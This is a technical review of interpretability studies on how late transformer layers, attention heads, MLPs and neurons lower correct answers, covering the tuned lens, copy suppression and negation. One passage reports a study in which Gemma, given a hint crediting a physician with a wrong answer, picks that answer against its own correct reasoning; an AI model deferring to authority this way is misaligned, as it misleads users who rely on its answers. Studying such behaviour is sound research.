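Some answers may appear to be missing from the middle layers only because the logit lens reads those layers badly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) identifies two causes. The logit lens ignores the remaining layers' updates to the residual stream, whose average is not zero, so it makes some tokens look too likely and others too unlikely on every prompt. The way the stream represents information also changes with depth, so a direction that represents a token at the final layer may mean something else at layer 10. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, two of the models tested, the logit lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers.

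The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = unembed(normalise(A h + b))

The vector b makes up for the average of the missing updates, and the matrix A converts the layer's format to that of the last layer. Setting A to the identity and b to zero gives the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues train A and b on ordinary text so that the lens's output matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This training doesn't use information about which answers are correct, so the lens can't learn facts that the model lacks.

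They used it to repeat the experiment in *Overthinking the Truth* on BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, for which the logit lens works poorly. When the prompts contained false worked examples, accuracy again peaked at an early layer and then fell to chance by the last. The uncorrected lens alone therefore does not explain why correct answers lost their early lead in the original experiment.

Gao also compared the two lenses on Qwen. The logit lens put 85.9% of answers in the late group and the tuned lens 85.7%, but they gave the same layer for only 74.9% of questions. Two unrelated lenses with those rates would both put the answer in the late group on 73.6% of questions, so the agreement is barely better than chance. The figures also imply that at least three-quarters of the answers that the logit lens found mid-network were not found there by the tuned lens. The lenses therefore agree on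 the overall rate but disagree on which prompts had an answer to suppress, which is what anyone looking for a suppressor needs to know. Ruscio and Thompson found more overlap, but it was still partial. The logit lens, a tuned lens and a trained probe each found roughly 25–40% of failures readable, while all three agreed on only 10–16%.

The tuned lens can hide a real lead that the correct answer had in the middle layers. The lens is trained to predict the final output, so if late layers regularly lower a certain kind of answer, it can learn to lower that answer in advance. It is safer to train the lens on general text than on prompts like those under study, and to report logit lens results alongside the tuned lens results.

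### Late layers also rescue correct answers

*Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) found the reverse of suppression in 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The middle layers can rank the wrong answer above the right one on prompts that the model goes on to answer correctly. The main test used 278 pairs of contexts that differ only in a detail such as a negation, which swaps the right and wrong answers.

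For each pair, Deng subtracted the logit difference in one context from that in the other, to cancel any constant bias toward one of the words. Suppose the logit for "allowed" is 3 higher than the logit for "forbidden" in a context that permits something, and 1 higher in a context that forbids it. The result is +2, so the context shifts the logits in the right direction even though "allowed" has the higher logit in both. In the middle layers the result often had the wrong sign, and the late layers corrected it. Final accuracy was at least 97% in every model.

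Deng tested whether the mid-layer preference for the wrong word was real by copying mid-layer states into a neutral prompt. The copied states pushed the output towards the wrong word, but in Llama the effect was only 0.023, whereas the logit lens had shown a dip of 0.72, so the lens can greatly exaggerate a reversal. The dip also shrank under a tuned lens trained on material like the test pairs and came back under one trained on general text, which suggests that the first tuned lens had learned the late correction.

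In another test, Deng silenced the last 15% of layers in a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on the negation pairs fell only from 98% to 95%. But the answer changed for 11% of pairs in the third with the deepest dips and for none in the third with the shallowest, so the late layers had been correcting a small, identifiable group of answers. A component that replaces the leading mid-network answer may therefore be useful on other prompts.

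### Decodable, erased or never computed

An answer that never ranks high under any lens may still be in the residual stream. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right value from the final residual stream on 73.9% of trials in which the model had output a wrong one, compared with about 2% expected from guessing. On those trials, no late layer had erased the value. For some questions in *Inside-Out* (2025), the model failed to produce the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet a probe ranked that answer above all the wrong ones once the researchers added it to the candidates. Probes also found the letter counts that Datta and colleagues' models failed to output.

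An answer that a probe can find may also be present in the logits. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small Qwen model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half the conclusions were valid, and the model answered "yes" every time. Given a random valid conclusion and a random invalid one, a probe scored the valid one higher 96% of the time, and the logit difference between "yes" and "no" did so 89% of the time. The model's output contained the right information, along with a large, nearly constant bias towards "yes". Moving the threshold for "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

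This sort of error could easily mislead an attribution study. Every component that contributes to the lean would look like a suppressor of "no" on an invalid conclusion, but would make much the same contribution on valid conclusions, where the lean helps.

Villuri and colleagues also built a task on which the model seems to have computed nothing. An ant follows a list of moves on a grid, and the model must say whether a proposed final position is right. On long paths, accuracy was 58% for the probe and 54% for the logit difference (chance is 50%). On short paths, it was 70% and 59%, so the model had worked out part of the answer.

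Erasure is harder to establish. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) gave three models multiple-choice medical questions with a hint that attributed a wrong answer to a board-certified physician. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell to 34% on questions it had answered correctly without the hint. They trained probes for the correct letter on runs without hints and applied them to runs with hints. Where the hint had changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% after layer 28 of 42, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The probes kept working on questions where the hint had not changed Gemma's answer.

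Joswin and colleagues interpret this as erasure of the correct answer. But accuracy below chance means the probes were still detecting a letter, usually the wrong one. In the runs without hints, the correct letter was usually also the one the model was about to output, so the probes may have learned to detect the upcoming output. Such probes would fail on every changed answer, even if the correct letter was still encoded in some other way. Probes trained on hinted runs would be a better test. At least some of the knowledge survived in one example where Gemma reasoned step by step. It described the patient's condition correctly with or without the hint, but when given the hint, it chose the hinted option, which contradicted its own description.

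Where the change happens is clearer than what it consists of. At the layer where the hinted answer overtook the correct one, the researchers measured how the hint had changed the residual stream, then added that difference to the run without a hint. This reproduced 63–82% of the changed answers across the three models. In Gemma that layer is only two-thirds of the way through the network, so a search confined to the last few layers would start too late.

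### Choosing the layer and the cases

"The correct answer led at some layer" is a weak criterion because it is easily met by chance. If a model has no information about a four-option question and the lens picks an option at random at each of 28 layers, the correct option has a more than 99.9% chance of leading at least once. Neighbouring layers give similar readings, so there are far fewer than 28 independent picks, but even five would give it a 76% chance. Each wrong option would be just as likely to lead at some layer, but checking only the correct option would miss this.

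An answer is much less likely to rank first in the whole vocabulary by luck. Still, a passage about a television series contains several numbers, and attention may raise more than one of them before the model reaches its answer. A count like Ma and colleagues' would be more informative alongside the rate at which other names or numbers from the passage ranked first.

There are two good ways to avoid choosing the layer with hindsight. Ruscio and Thompson scored every decoy at its own best layer, so the correct answer had no advantage. Villuri and colleagues chose the layer on one set of logical structures and tested it on another. They got layer 18 on every split, so the choice hardly mattered in their case.

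A study of last-layer reversals also needs to check that its final lens reading matches the model's output. Common software returns the last state already normalised, and Ruscio and Thompson normalised it again in an earlier version of their study. The doubly normalised state gave the model's top token only 16–88% of the time, and 96–100% after the correction. An error like this could make last-layer reversals appear where there were none.

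In a fair study of suppression, researchers set the rule for selecting cases before they look at the component scores. The rule should specify what counts as an error, which lens and range of layers to use, and how far ahead the correct token must be. The researchers then apply it to every prompt and report how many errors pass, so that a suppressor found in 50 selected errors isn't used to explain all 500.

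The same analysis then has to be run on similar prompts that the model gets right. *Semantic Gravity Wells* makes this comparison for words the model is told to avoid. Without that instruction, the word's probability rises almost identically in prompts where the model will obey the instruction once it is added and in prompts where it won't. With the instruction, the two groups separate only in layers 22–27, so those layers are a reasonable place to look. The comparison also works for single components. If a late MLP contributes −1.1 to the logit difference on errors and −1.0 on correct answers, only the −0.1 difference can help explain why the model failed.

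## When do attention heads lower the correct answer?

An attention head can lower the correct answer's lead in two main ways. It can attend to the correct token in the prompt and reduce its logit, or attend to a wrong answer and increase that answer's logit. Researchers have found heads of both kinds, and at least some of them are useful on other prompts.

### Two heads that push against the right name

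The best-known suppressing heads were found in a task that the model gets right. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, completes sentences in which one of two people gives the other something. For example, the correct completion of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, and the model ranked the correct name higher 99.3% of the time.

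To find the heads that affect the answer directly, Wang and colleagues replaced one head's output at a time with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. They held all the other heads fixed, so the change could reach the logits only directly through the residual stream or through later MLPs. Replacing head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero) cut the logit difference sharply. These heads, the "name movers", attend to "Mary" and copy it into the prediction. Replacing 10.7 or 11.10 raised the logit difference. These two heads also attend to "Mary", but they write roughly the opposite of what a name mover writes, so the researchers called them negative name movers.

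Name movers generally promote whichever name they attend to, while negative heads suppress it. Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. For the name movers, that name was among the five most promoted tokens more than 95% of the time. For the negative heads, it was among the five most suppressed tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

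They also removed the negative heads from a reduced model, in which they kept only the 26 heads they considered responsible for the task and replaced the other heads' outputs with averages.

| Negative heads removed | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 3.10 |
| 11.10 only | 3.13 |
| 10.7 only | 3.27 |
| Both | 4.07 |

The two heads together reduce the correct name's lead by almost one logit. Removing only one recovers less than a fifth of that, because either head alone can produce most of the reduction. Someone who tested the heads one at a time could easily conclude that neither mattered.

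A head can also lower the correct answer indirectly, by changing where later heads attend. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 of the same model attend to the second "John" and shift the name movers' attention away from the first one. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the two names had swapped roles, and the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16 because the name movers now attended to "John" and copied it. DLA would therefore attribute much of the drop to the name movers, although the intervention was in earlier layers.

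Something similar may happen without any intervention. If the prompt also contains the sentence "Mary had a good day", both names appear twice, and the model ranks "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. The heads in layers 7 and 8 then attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", though Wang and colleagues did not establish that this causes the errors.

### Copy suppression

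*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) explains what head 10.7 (L10H7 in the paper's notation) does on ordinary text. The head's function is not specific to names.

In the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict that the next word is "love", which is already in the text, so the residual stream at "and" contains a vector that favours "love". L10H7 then attends back to the earlier "love" and writes a vector that lowers its logit, which helps the real continuation, "war". The head goes through the same steps on the Mary and John sentences, except that the copied word is now the right answer. The name movers predict "Mary", and L10H7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit.

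Much of the evidence comes from the head's weights. A head sets its attention by comparing a query vector, computed from the stream at the current position, with a key vector from each earlier position. If L10H7 suppresses copying, a stream that predicts a token should produce a query that matches that token's key. McDougall and colleagues checked this for all of the about 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, using each token's unembedding vector as the stream. For 95.72% of tokens, the best-matching key was the token's own.

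The head seems to look up predicted tokens specifically, rather than match any two similar vectors. Similarity alone could have explained the result of this test, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. To check, the researchers replaced the unembedding vector on the query side with the token's representation after the first MLP, which they were already using on the key side. If the head were matching similar vectors, this should have improved the match, but the match was much weaker.

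Next they calculated what the head writes when it attends to a token. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". On real text, the figure was 78.24% among tokens that received more than 10% of the head's attention.

The token a head suppresses most is often a different form of the token it attends to. A head attending to "prisons", for example, may lower "prison" the most. To find out why a model's logit for the correct answer fell, a researcher should therefore search the prompt for plurals, other verb forms and different capitalisations of the answer as well as the answer itself.

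### What the 76.9% figure measures

McDougall and colleagues say that copy suppression explains 76.9% of L10H7's effect. To get this number, they stripped the head down to copy suppression and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They made two cuts:

- **What the head writes.** From each earlier position, they kept only the part of the head's output that lay along the unembedding vector of the token at that position, and only if it lowered that token's logit.
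- **Where the output comes from.** They kept the output from the 5% of earlier tokens that the stream predicted most strongly at the current position, and replaced the rest with averages.

They measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They then compared it with the change from replacing the head's whole direct contribution with an average:

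effect explained = 1 − (divergence with the stripped-down head) ÷ (divergence with the head averaged out)

A score of 100% would mean that the stripped-down head left the predictions unchanged, and 0% that it did no better than replacing the head's output with its average. Restricting only what the head writes gave 81.1%, restricting only where the output comes from gave 95.2%, and restricting both gave 76.9%. The score rose to 88.1% on the 1% of predictions where the head mattered most.

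L10H7's 76.9% should be compared with the scores of other heads rather than with zero. When McDougall and colleagues ran the same kind of ablation on the other heads in the last three layers, many scored over 50%. L10H7 still scored highest, so the test does distinguish it, but part of its score must come from things that many heads have in common. The score also depends on the measure, and was 45% when they used the size of the change in loss on each token instead of KL divergence.

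The head's trigger is the least understood part. A stricter version of the test let the head's attention depend only on which earlier tokens were present and how strongly the stream predicted each one, and it recovered just 25% of the head's effect. Allowing for related words and fitting two constants for each token raised this to 61%. L10H7 must therefore respond to something in the stream besides the logit lens prediction, and a strong mid-network prediction of a repeated word doesn't guarantee that the head will suppress it.

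### Why a head that hurts on one task can help overall

Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative heads help the model hedge. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually comes next, so a confident mistake produces a very large loss.

For example, earlier layers might put a copied word 3 logits ahead of its only serious alternative, giving it a probability of 95%, and a head might then reduce that lead by 1 logit.

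| | Loss without the head | Loss with the head |
|---|---|---|
| The copied word is right | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| The copied word is wrong | 3.05 | 2.13 |

The head lowers the average loss as long as copying is wrong more than about 8% of the time. If copying is wrong 10% of the time, for example, the head makes nine out of ten predictions slightly worse but improves the tenth by more than enough to compensate. In the Mary and John sentences, copying the name that appears only once is always right, so results from that task show only the harm the head does.

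Measurements on ordinary web text fit this account. In the published version of the study, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) found that averaging out L10H7's direct path to the logits raised the loss by 0.0102, from about 3.03. Averaging out its indirect paths raised it by only 0.0016, so DLA captures most of what this head does. In a sample from the 5% of predictions where the head helped most, 80% were cases of copy suppression. L10H7 also makes the model less confident, unlike most late heads, which make it more confident.

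The preprint reports that L10H7 worsens almost as many predictions as it improves. Most heads in the last three layers of GPT-2 small also have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of tokens, although they help on average. A researcher who looks only at the model's errors will therefore find many heads that have negative scores but are behaving normally.

Testing a head only on a narrow task can also make a general behaviour look specialised. Earlier work had found "anti-induction" heads, which suppress the correct next token when a sequence of random tokens repeats. McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several model families on this task and on the names task. Among heads that suppressed the right answer on both tasks, the two scores were strongly correlated. A single mechanism, copy suppression, would explain the behaviour on both tasks.

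It is unclear how much of this carries over to current models. McDougall and colleagues found copy-suppressing heads in models up to Llama-2 13B, but the heads were weaker in larger models, and the researchers did not work out the mechanism there. L10H7 is well understood, but it may be an unusually clean example.

### Heads that copy a wrong label

The heads in *Overthinking the Truth* lower the correct answer's lead by raising a wrong answer. The researchers gave models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, with the labels shifted so that every member of a class had the same wrong label. In a toy version, the prompt might label tomato, garlic and kale as "sport" and then give beet for the model to label.

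As the number of false examples grew, GPT-J increasingly chose the shifted label over the other wrong ones, so its errors were not simply random. In the early layers, its intermediate predictions were about equally accurate with true and false examples. On all but two datasets, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14.

To find which late components were responsible, the researchers zeroed the heads, the MLPs or both. The table shows accuracy with false examples, averaged over 14 datasets, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

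| | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 42.0% | 37.4% | 45.2% |
| Late heads removed | 46.1% | 47.6% | 44.4% |
| Late MLPs removed | 42.9% | 38.0% | 44.8% |
| Late layers removed | 44.6% | 47.7% | 46.1% |

In GPT-J, removing the late heads raised accuracy by 10.2 points, removing the late layers by 10.3, and removing the late MLPs by about half a point. With true examples, removing the late heads only lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 64.5%. In GPT-NeoX, none of the three removals changed accuracy by more than a standard error, so the GPT-J result is not a general rule about late attention.

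The researchers then scored each head in GPT-J by how much it attended to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the question, minus its average attention to the labels of the other classes. For "beet", a high-scoring head would attend to the labels that follow "tomato" and "garlic". Zeroing the top five heads closed an average of 38.9% of the gap in accuracy between true and false examples, with only a small loss of accuracy on true ones. The researchers chose these "false induction heads" using the toy task alone, so the behaviour evidently carries over to real tasks. When only half the examples were false, the average reduction was 15.1%, and the gap grew on some datasets.

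On the toy task, the five heads raised the shifted label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's. For random sets of five heads, the average was −0.04. The researchers normalised each head's output separately, so the 6.5 shows which label the heads favour but not their share of the final logit difference.

L10H7 and the false induction heads both appear as suppressors when scored by logit difference. You can tell them apart by splitting each head's score across earlier positions, then checking which token the head attends to and whether it raises or lowers that token's logit.

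| The head attends to | It copies the token | It writes against the token |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | Helps (name movers on "Mary") | Hurts (L10H7 on "Mary") |
| A wrong answer | Hurts (false induction heads on "sport") | Helps (L10H7 on "love") |

L10H7 appears twice in the last column because it behaves the same way in both cases. The false induction heads presumably do much the same thing when the labels are true, in which case they copy the right answer. Even when the labels are false, it is debatable whether these heads are malfunctioning. If a user calls every vegetable a sport, "sport" is arguably the right way to continue the prompt.

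### Late attention and the word "not"

Late attention can also favour a wrong answer when the prompt contains no false information. The main test in *How Language Models Process Negation* used 648 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair was negated, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and the other had "indeed" in place of "not". The model was right if it gave the correct answer a higher logit than the answer to the other prompt. For the negated prompt above, "dog" had to have a higher logit than "frog".

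Six models with roughly 7 billion parameters did well on the plain prompts and hardly better than chance on the negated ones. The word "not" shifted the logit difference towards the negated answer in at least 95% of pairs, but often not by enough to put that answer ahead.

The researchers tested whether late attention was responsible with an intervention they call attention sinking. From a chosen layer onward, heads could attend only to the current token and the first token of the prompt, which is a start marker with no information about the question. The heads could no longer bring in information from the rest of the prompt, but they still produced an output, and the MLPs ran as usual. This is probably less disruptive than zeroing the heads, because on average these models already put 64–80% of the final position's attention on those two tokens.

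| Model | Plain prompts | Negated prompts | Negated prompts, late attention restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 66.1% |
| Mistral | 96.3% | 45.2% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 68.7% |

With the same restriction, accuracy on the plain prompts stayed close to normal. The last column somewhat overstates the gains, because the researchers picked the best starting layer for each model using the same prompts they tested on. That might account for part of the 8-point gains in the two Qwen models, but it is unlikely to explain the gains of 15 to 21 points in the other four. The models still answered about a third of the negated prompts incorrectly, so late attention explains only some of the errors.

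Reading the answer from an intermediate layer with the logit lens gave smaller gains. The best layer reached between 53.6% and 61.6%, depending on the model. The logit lens also discards the later MLPs, so those MLPs seem to be useful here.

The researchers also restricted attention in Llama 3.1 a few layers at a time. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply when they restricted it around layer 14, rose when they restricted it around layer 17, and changed little when they restricted it in much later layers. The attention that handles "not" is therefore only about three layers before the attention that works against it, so switching off "late attention" from slightly too early a layer would remove both.

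The helpful attention around layer 14 also suppresses some tokens. For a prompt about something that is not a gas, its output promotes "solid", and for one about somewhere not in Europe, it lowers "Europeans", as the prompt requires. Using a language model as a judge, the researchers found that this attention promoted tokens related to the negated idea in more than 80% of prompts and suppressed tokens related to the original idea in more than 30%.

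The study calls the harmful components "shortcut attention heads" and describes them as promoting words associated with the named concept. That is plausible, but attention sinking disables every head in a layer, so it does not show which heads are responsible. A change in accuracy also cannot show whether those heads raise the logit for "frog" or lower the logit for "dog". A natural next step would be to apply DLA to the individual heads around layer 17 and score each answer separately.

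### Heads that enforce a rule

In some tasks, a good attention head should mostly suppress tokens. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained a small eight-layer transformer on step-by-step Sudoku solutions, and it gets 98.4% of cells right. Its vocabulary has a separate token for each possible placement, such as a 5 in row 3, column 4.

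Several heads in the middle layers attend mainly to one part of the grid, such as a box or a group of three columns. Kniazev and Fijalkow used DLA to see what these heads write. They found that the head covering a column lowers the logits for placing a digit anywhere in that column if the digit is already there, and raises them if it is missing.

They then replaced the outputs of three such heads with averages, one head at a time, and measured the logits of illegal placements.

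| Part of the grid the head covers | Change there | Change in a similar part it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Box 5 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

The causal test therefore agrees with DLA, and each head's suppression is limited to its own part of the grid. The test measured logits rather than mistakes, so it doesn't show how often the model would break the rules without these heads.

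If the model had wrongly placed a 5 in row 7, the head that covers rows 7–9 would lower the logit for a 5 in the cell of that row where it belongs, and DLA would correctly list the head as a suppressor of the right answer. But the head would be applying the rules properly to a board that already contained a mistake, and removing it would make illegal placements more likely on every other board. A negative score shows what a head did on one prompt. To decide whether the head is at fault, a researcher also needs to know what it was responding to and what it does on prompts the model gets right.

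## When does the MLP lower the correct answer?

Datta and colleagues make the most direct claim that late MLPs suppress correct answers, in their study of letter counting. On prompts the model got wrong, they used the logit lens to track the probability of the model's wrong answer minus the probability of the correct count. The table shows roughly how many percentage points each late sublayer added to this gap.

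| | Qwen2.5-3B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last MLP | 4 | negligible |
| Last layer's attention heads | 9 | 0.2 |
| Last MLP | 8 | 7.5 |

These figures are averages over about 100 errors per model. They compare softmax probabilities before and after each sublayer, so unlike DLA scores, they also include the effect of rescaling everything already in the residual stream. The study did not try to repair the errors, so it doesn't show whether removing these sublayers' outputs would produce the right count.

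The gap can also widen while the correct answer gains probability. Suppose that before the last layer "1" has a probability of 20%, the correct "2" has 10%, and other tokens share the rest. If the layer adds 2 to the logits of both digits, "1" rises to 51% and "2" to 25%. The correct answer is now two and a half times as likely as before, and the logit difference between the digits hasn't changed, but the gap has grown from 10 points to about 25. Something like this may have happened in Qwen. Datta and colleagues also write that its last layer raises the probability of the model's usual answer by about 30%. If that means 30 points on the same prompts, and the gap grew by 17 points, then the correct count must have gained about 13 points.

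### Suppression or a default answer?

Qwen answers "1" to nearly every counting prompt. The correct counts were split evenly among 1, 2 and 3, so in almost all of its errors, the model wrote "1" when the answer was 2 or 3. If the last MLP added the same push towards "1" on every prompt, it would widen the gap on all of these errors. It would also help when the correct count was 1, but a sample of only errors excludes those prompts.

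On the missing prompts, where the answer is 1, a default would raise the correct count, while a suppressor of correct counts would lower it. Datta and colleagues describe the last MLP as amplifying simple answer strategies, which fits a default at least as well as it fits their term "negative circuits". Their instruction-tuned models also suggest a default, since most of them switched to alternating between "1" and "2" while the late layers looked much the same under the logit lens.

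LLaMA spreads its answers almost evenly over the three counts, so selecting only errors causes a different problem here. If the last MLP pushed towards one of the counts more or less at random, LLaMA would be more likely to make errors on the prompts where the MLP pushed towards a wrong count. An average over errors would then show suppression even if the MLP helped just as much on the prompts that LLaMA got right.

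Some of the information about the count also seems to be lost before the late layers could suppress it. Probes recovered the count with more than 80% accuracy at the last token of the word, but less than 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

Datta and colleagues found some support for late suppression in activation patching, where one attention head in Qwen, L32 H4, had a consistently negative score of around 10–15%. They place this head in the final layer, but three layers come after it, because Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers and TransformerLens, the library they used, numbers them from zero. The head therefore can't account for any of the 9 points that the logit lens assigns to the last layer's attention. The patching also used different prompts, on which the model leaned towards the correct count. When the researchers combined scores across token positions,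 they weighted each score by its own size, which exaggerates the large ones. For example, scores of −0.3 and +0.1 have a plain average of −0.1 but a weighted average of −0.2.

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), a similar study, did try removing the MLP. It examines how models count repeated tokens, and attributes each wrong answer to a single MLP at 85–93% of the network's depth. In one Llama-3.2-1B example, the correct count was 10. The logit lens favoured "12" before layer 14 and after that layer's attention, but "8" after its MLP. Zeroing the MLP changed the output from "8" to "16" in some conditions and had no effect in others, and it never produced "10". The MLP replaced one wrong answer with another, so calling it a suppressor of the correct count would wrongly suggest that removing the MLP restores it.

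In the sign errors studied by Agarwal and colleagues, removing MLPs weakened the wrong answer, but usually only when they removed several together. Outside Llama, removing a single MLP changed the written sign's lead by at most 0.63 logits, and removing a single head changed it by at most 0.46 in any model. Removing all the late MLPs they had identified cut the lead by 0.9 to 7.1 logits in three of the five models, more than removing any of 40 random sets of five layers.

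### A last layer that limits overconfidence

In an earlier study, *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) proposed a purpose for late suppression. They gave GPT-2 small 225 prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". The country's name becomes prominent in the residual stream at layer 9, and the capital overtakes it at layer 10. In layer 11, the last layer, both probabilities drop sharply.

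Lv and colleagues explain the drop as protection against confident mistakes, much as Wang and colleagues explained negative name movers. They propose that the last layer does this in two steps. First, most of its heads attend to the prompt's first token, and some of them write common tokens such as "the" and "and" into the stream, which dilutes the capital's share. The MLP then moves the stream towards an "average token", the mean of all the unembedding vectors weighted by each token's frequency in the training text.

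To isolate the MLP's part in this, they approximated its output by a linear regression:

m ≈ b + w₁o₁ + … + w₁₂o₁₂ + w_r x

Here o₁ to o₁₂ are the outputs of the layer's heads, and x is the stream entering the layer. Each w is a single number, the same on every prompt. A positive w means the MLP amplifies that head's output, and a negative w means the MLP partly cancels it, a form of compensation that can distort attribution. The intercept b is a vector, also the same on every prompt, so it captures whatever the MLP adds regardless of the country.

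The fit is probably looser than it looks. Lv and colleagues report an error of 1.65% for the last layer, calculated by dividing the root mean squared error by the norm of the whole output vector, which has 768 entries. If they take the mean over entries, as is usual, the norm of the error vector is √768, or about 28, times the root mean squared error. The real error would then be about 46% of the output's norm.

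The repair directly tests what happens when b is removed, so it doesn't depend on a close fit. The researchers first restricted the last layer's heads to attending only to the current position, then also subtracted b from the stream. The table gives the capital's probability at two points in the last layer.

| | After the heads | After the MLP (final output) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 13.41% | 5.53% |
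| Heads restricted | 31.68% | 15.51% |
| Heads restricted and b subtracted | 31.68% | 25.93% |

The rise from 5.53% to 25.93% therefore combines two interventions. Restricting the heads adds about 1.1 to the log-odds, and subtracting b adds about 0.6 more. Blocking the heads one at a time did not remove the suppression, so it seems to be spread over many of them.

The proposal that b points towards an average token has weaker support. For GPT-2 medium and large, Lv and colleagues projected b onto the plane containing the capital's vector and the average token's, then compared it with the direction from the capital to the average token. The cosine similarities were 0.976 and 0.661, but a random direction in the plane would match at least this well about 7% and 27% of the time. In GPT-2 small the projected similarity was relatively small, although b itself had a similarity of 0.933 with the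 average token. The researchers call the hypothesis anecdotal and tested it only in GPT-2 models, because they lacked the other models' training text.

It is also doubtful that b limits overconfidence as such. Because b is a constant vector, it would push towards common words on these prompts just as hard when the model was unsure of the capital as when it was confident. That makes it closer to a default, which is reasonable because "The capital of France is" could continue with "not" or "a" as well as with "Paris". Lv and colleagues found that GPT-2 small tends towards such safe words when the prompt has no worked examples, and that the last-layer drop is smaller when it has some.

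In larger models too, one part of the account holds without the other. In Llama-2-7B, only one head in the last layer attends mostly to the first token, and the heads together raise the capital's probability. The last MLP still lowers it, and subtracting part of the intercept again reduces the effect. The capital's probability is 29.1% in this model and 76.6% after fine-tuning for chat.

### An MLP output that looks irrelevant

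A search of this kind can easily miss a component such as MLP10, the MLP one layer earlier in GPT-2 small. The country has a higher probability than the capital before MLP10 and a lower one after it. But when Lv and colleagues decoded MLP10's output on its own, by passing it through the final normalisation and unembedding, both names had a probability of 0.

For example, suppose the stream gives the country a logit of 14 and the capital 13.6, and the MLP adds 0.2 to the country and 1.0 to the capital. The capital now leads by 14.6 to 14.2. But if we decode the MLP's output alone, the capital's logit is only 1.0. In a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, its probability is below 0.01% if most of the other logits are near zero. Softmax shows which tokens the output favours most overall, which has little to do with whether it changes the order of two tokens that the stream already favours.

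Cosine similarities can mislead here too. MLP10's output had an average similarity of 0.048 with the country's unembedding vector and 0.034 with the capital's, which alone would suggest it slightly favours the country. These figures leave out the lengths of the vectors and the gain of the final normalisation. DLA includes both, and in the example it gives the MLP a score of +0.8 for the capital over the country, before any rescaling.

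A suppressor can be missed in the same way. An MLP can reduce the correct answer's lead over its rival by 0.8 even if neither token is near the top or bottom of the list of tokens decoded from the MLP's output.

### Neurons that suppress tokens

An MLP's score is the sum of its neurons' scores, and some neurons lower the logits of particular tokens. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) finds these neurons from the weights alone. It multiplies each neuron's output vector by the unembedding, which gives the neuron's effect on every token's logit. Most of these effects are near zero, but a prediction neuron has a few large positive effects on related tokens, and a suppression neuron has a few large negative ones. These few extreme values give both types high kurtosis, with positive skew for prediction neurons and negative skew for suppression neurons.

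In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) counted prediction neurons and suppression neurons in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models. Prediction neurons appear around the middle of the network, peak in number at about 85% of its depth and then decline. Suppression neurons outnumber them in the last few layers.

The last layers don't necessarily lower the correct answer. Lad and colleagues think suppression neurons can either sharpen a prediction by lowering wrong tokens or flatten it by lowering the leading token, and that both happen. In some Pythia models, the logit-lens prediction becomes more spread out in the final layers, which suggests that late suppression sometimes reduces overconfidence. They also trained small classifiers to predict from a neuron's activity whether the next token would be "-ing". The best single-neuron classifiers used suppression neurons and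 did about as well as the model itself.

The label also assumes that the neuron's activation is positive, which is reasonable in these three model families but not in the gated MLPs of most recent models. For a particular error, a neuron's DLA score is a better guide than its label.

### Neurons that change confidence

Other neurons mainly change the model's confidence. The main example is entropy neurons, which change the entropy of the model's output (how spread out its probabilities are) through the final normalisation scale, so DLA captures little of their effect. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) identifies where these neurons write and when they become active.

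GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and the unembedding maps about a dozen of them to almost nothing. Entropy neurons write large vectors into those dimensions. To measure how much of their effect depends on the LayerNorm scale, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron's activation to its average, once letting the scale change and once holding it fixed. Holding the scale fixed did not significantly change the effect on the loss for randomly chosen neurons, but it removed all but a small fraction of the effect for some entropy neurons.

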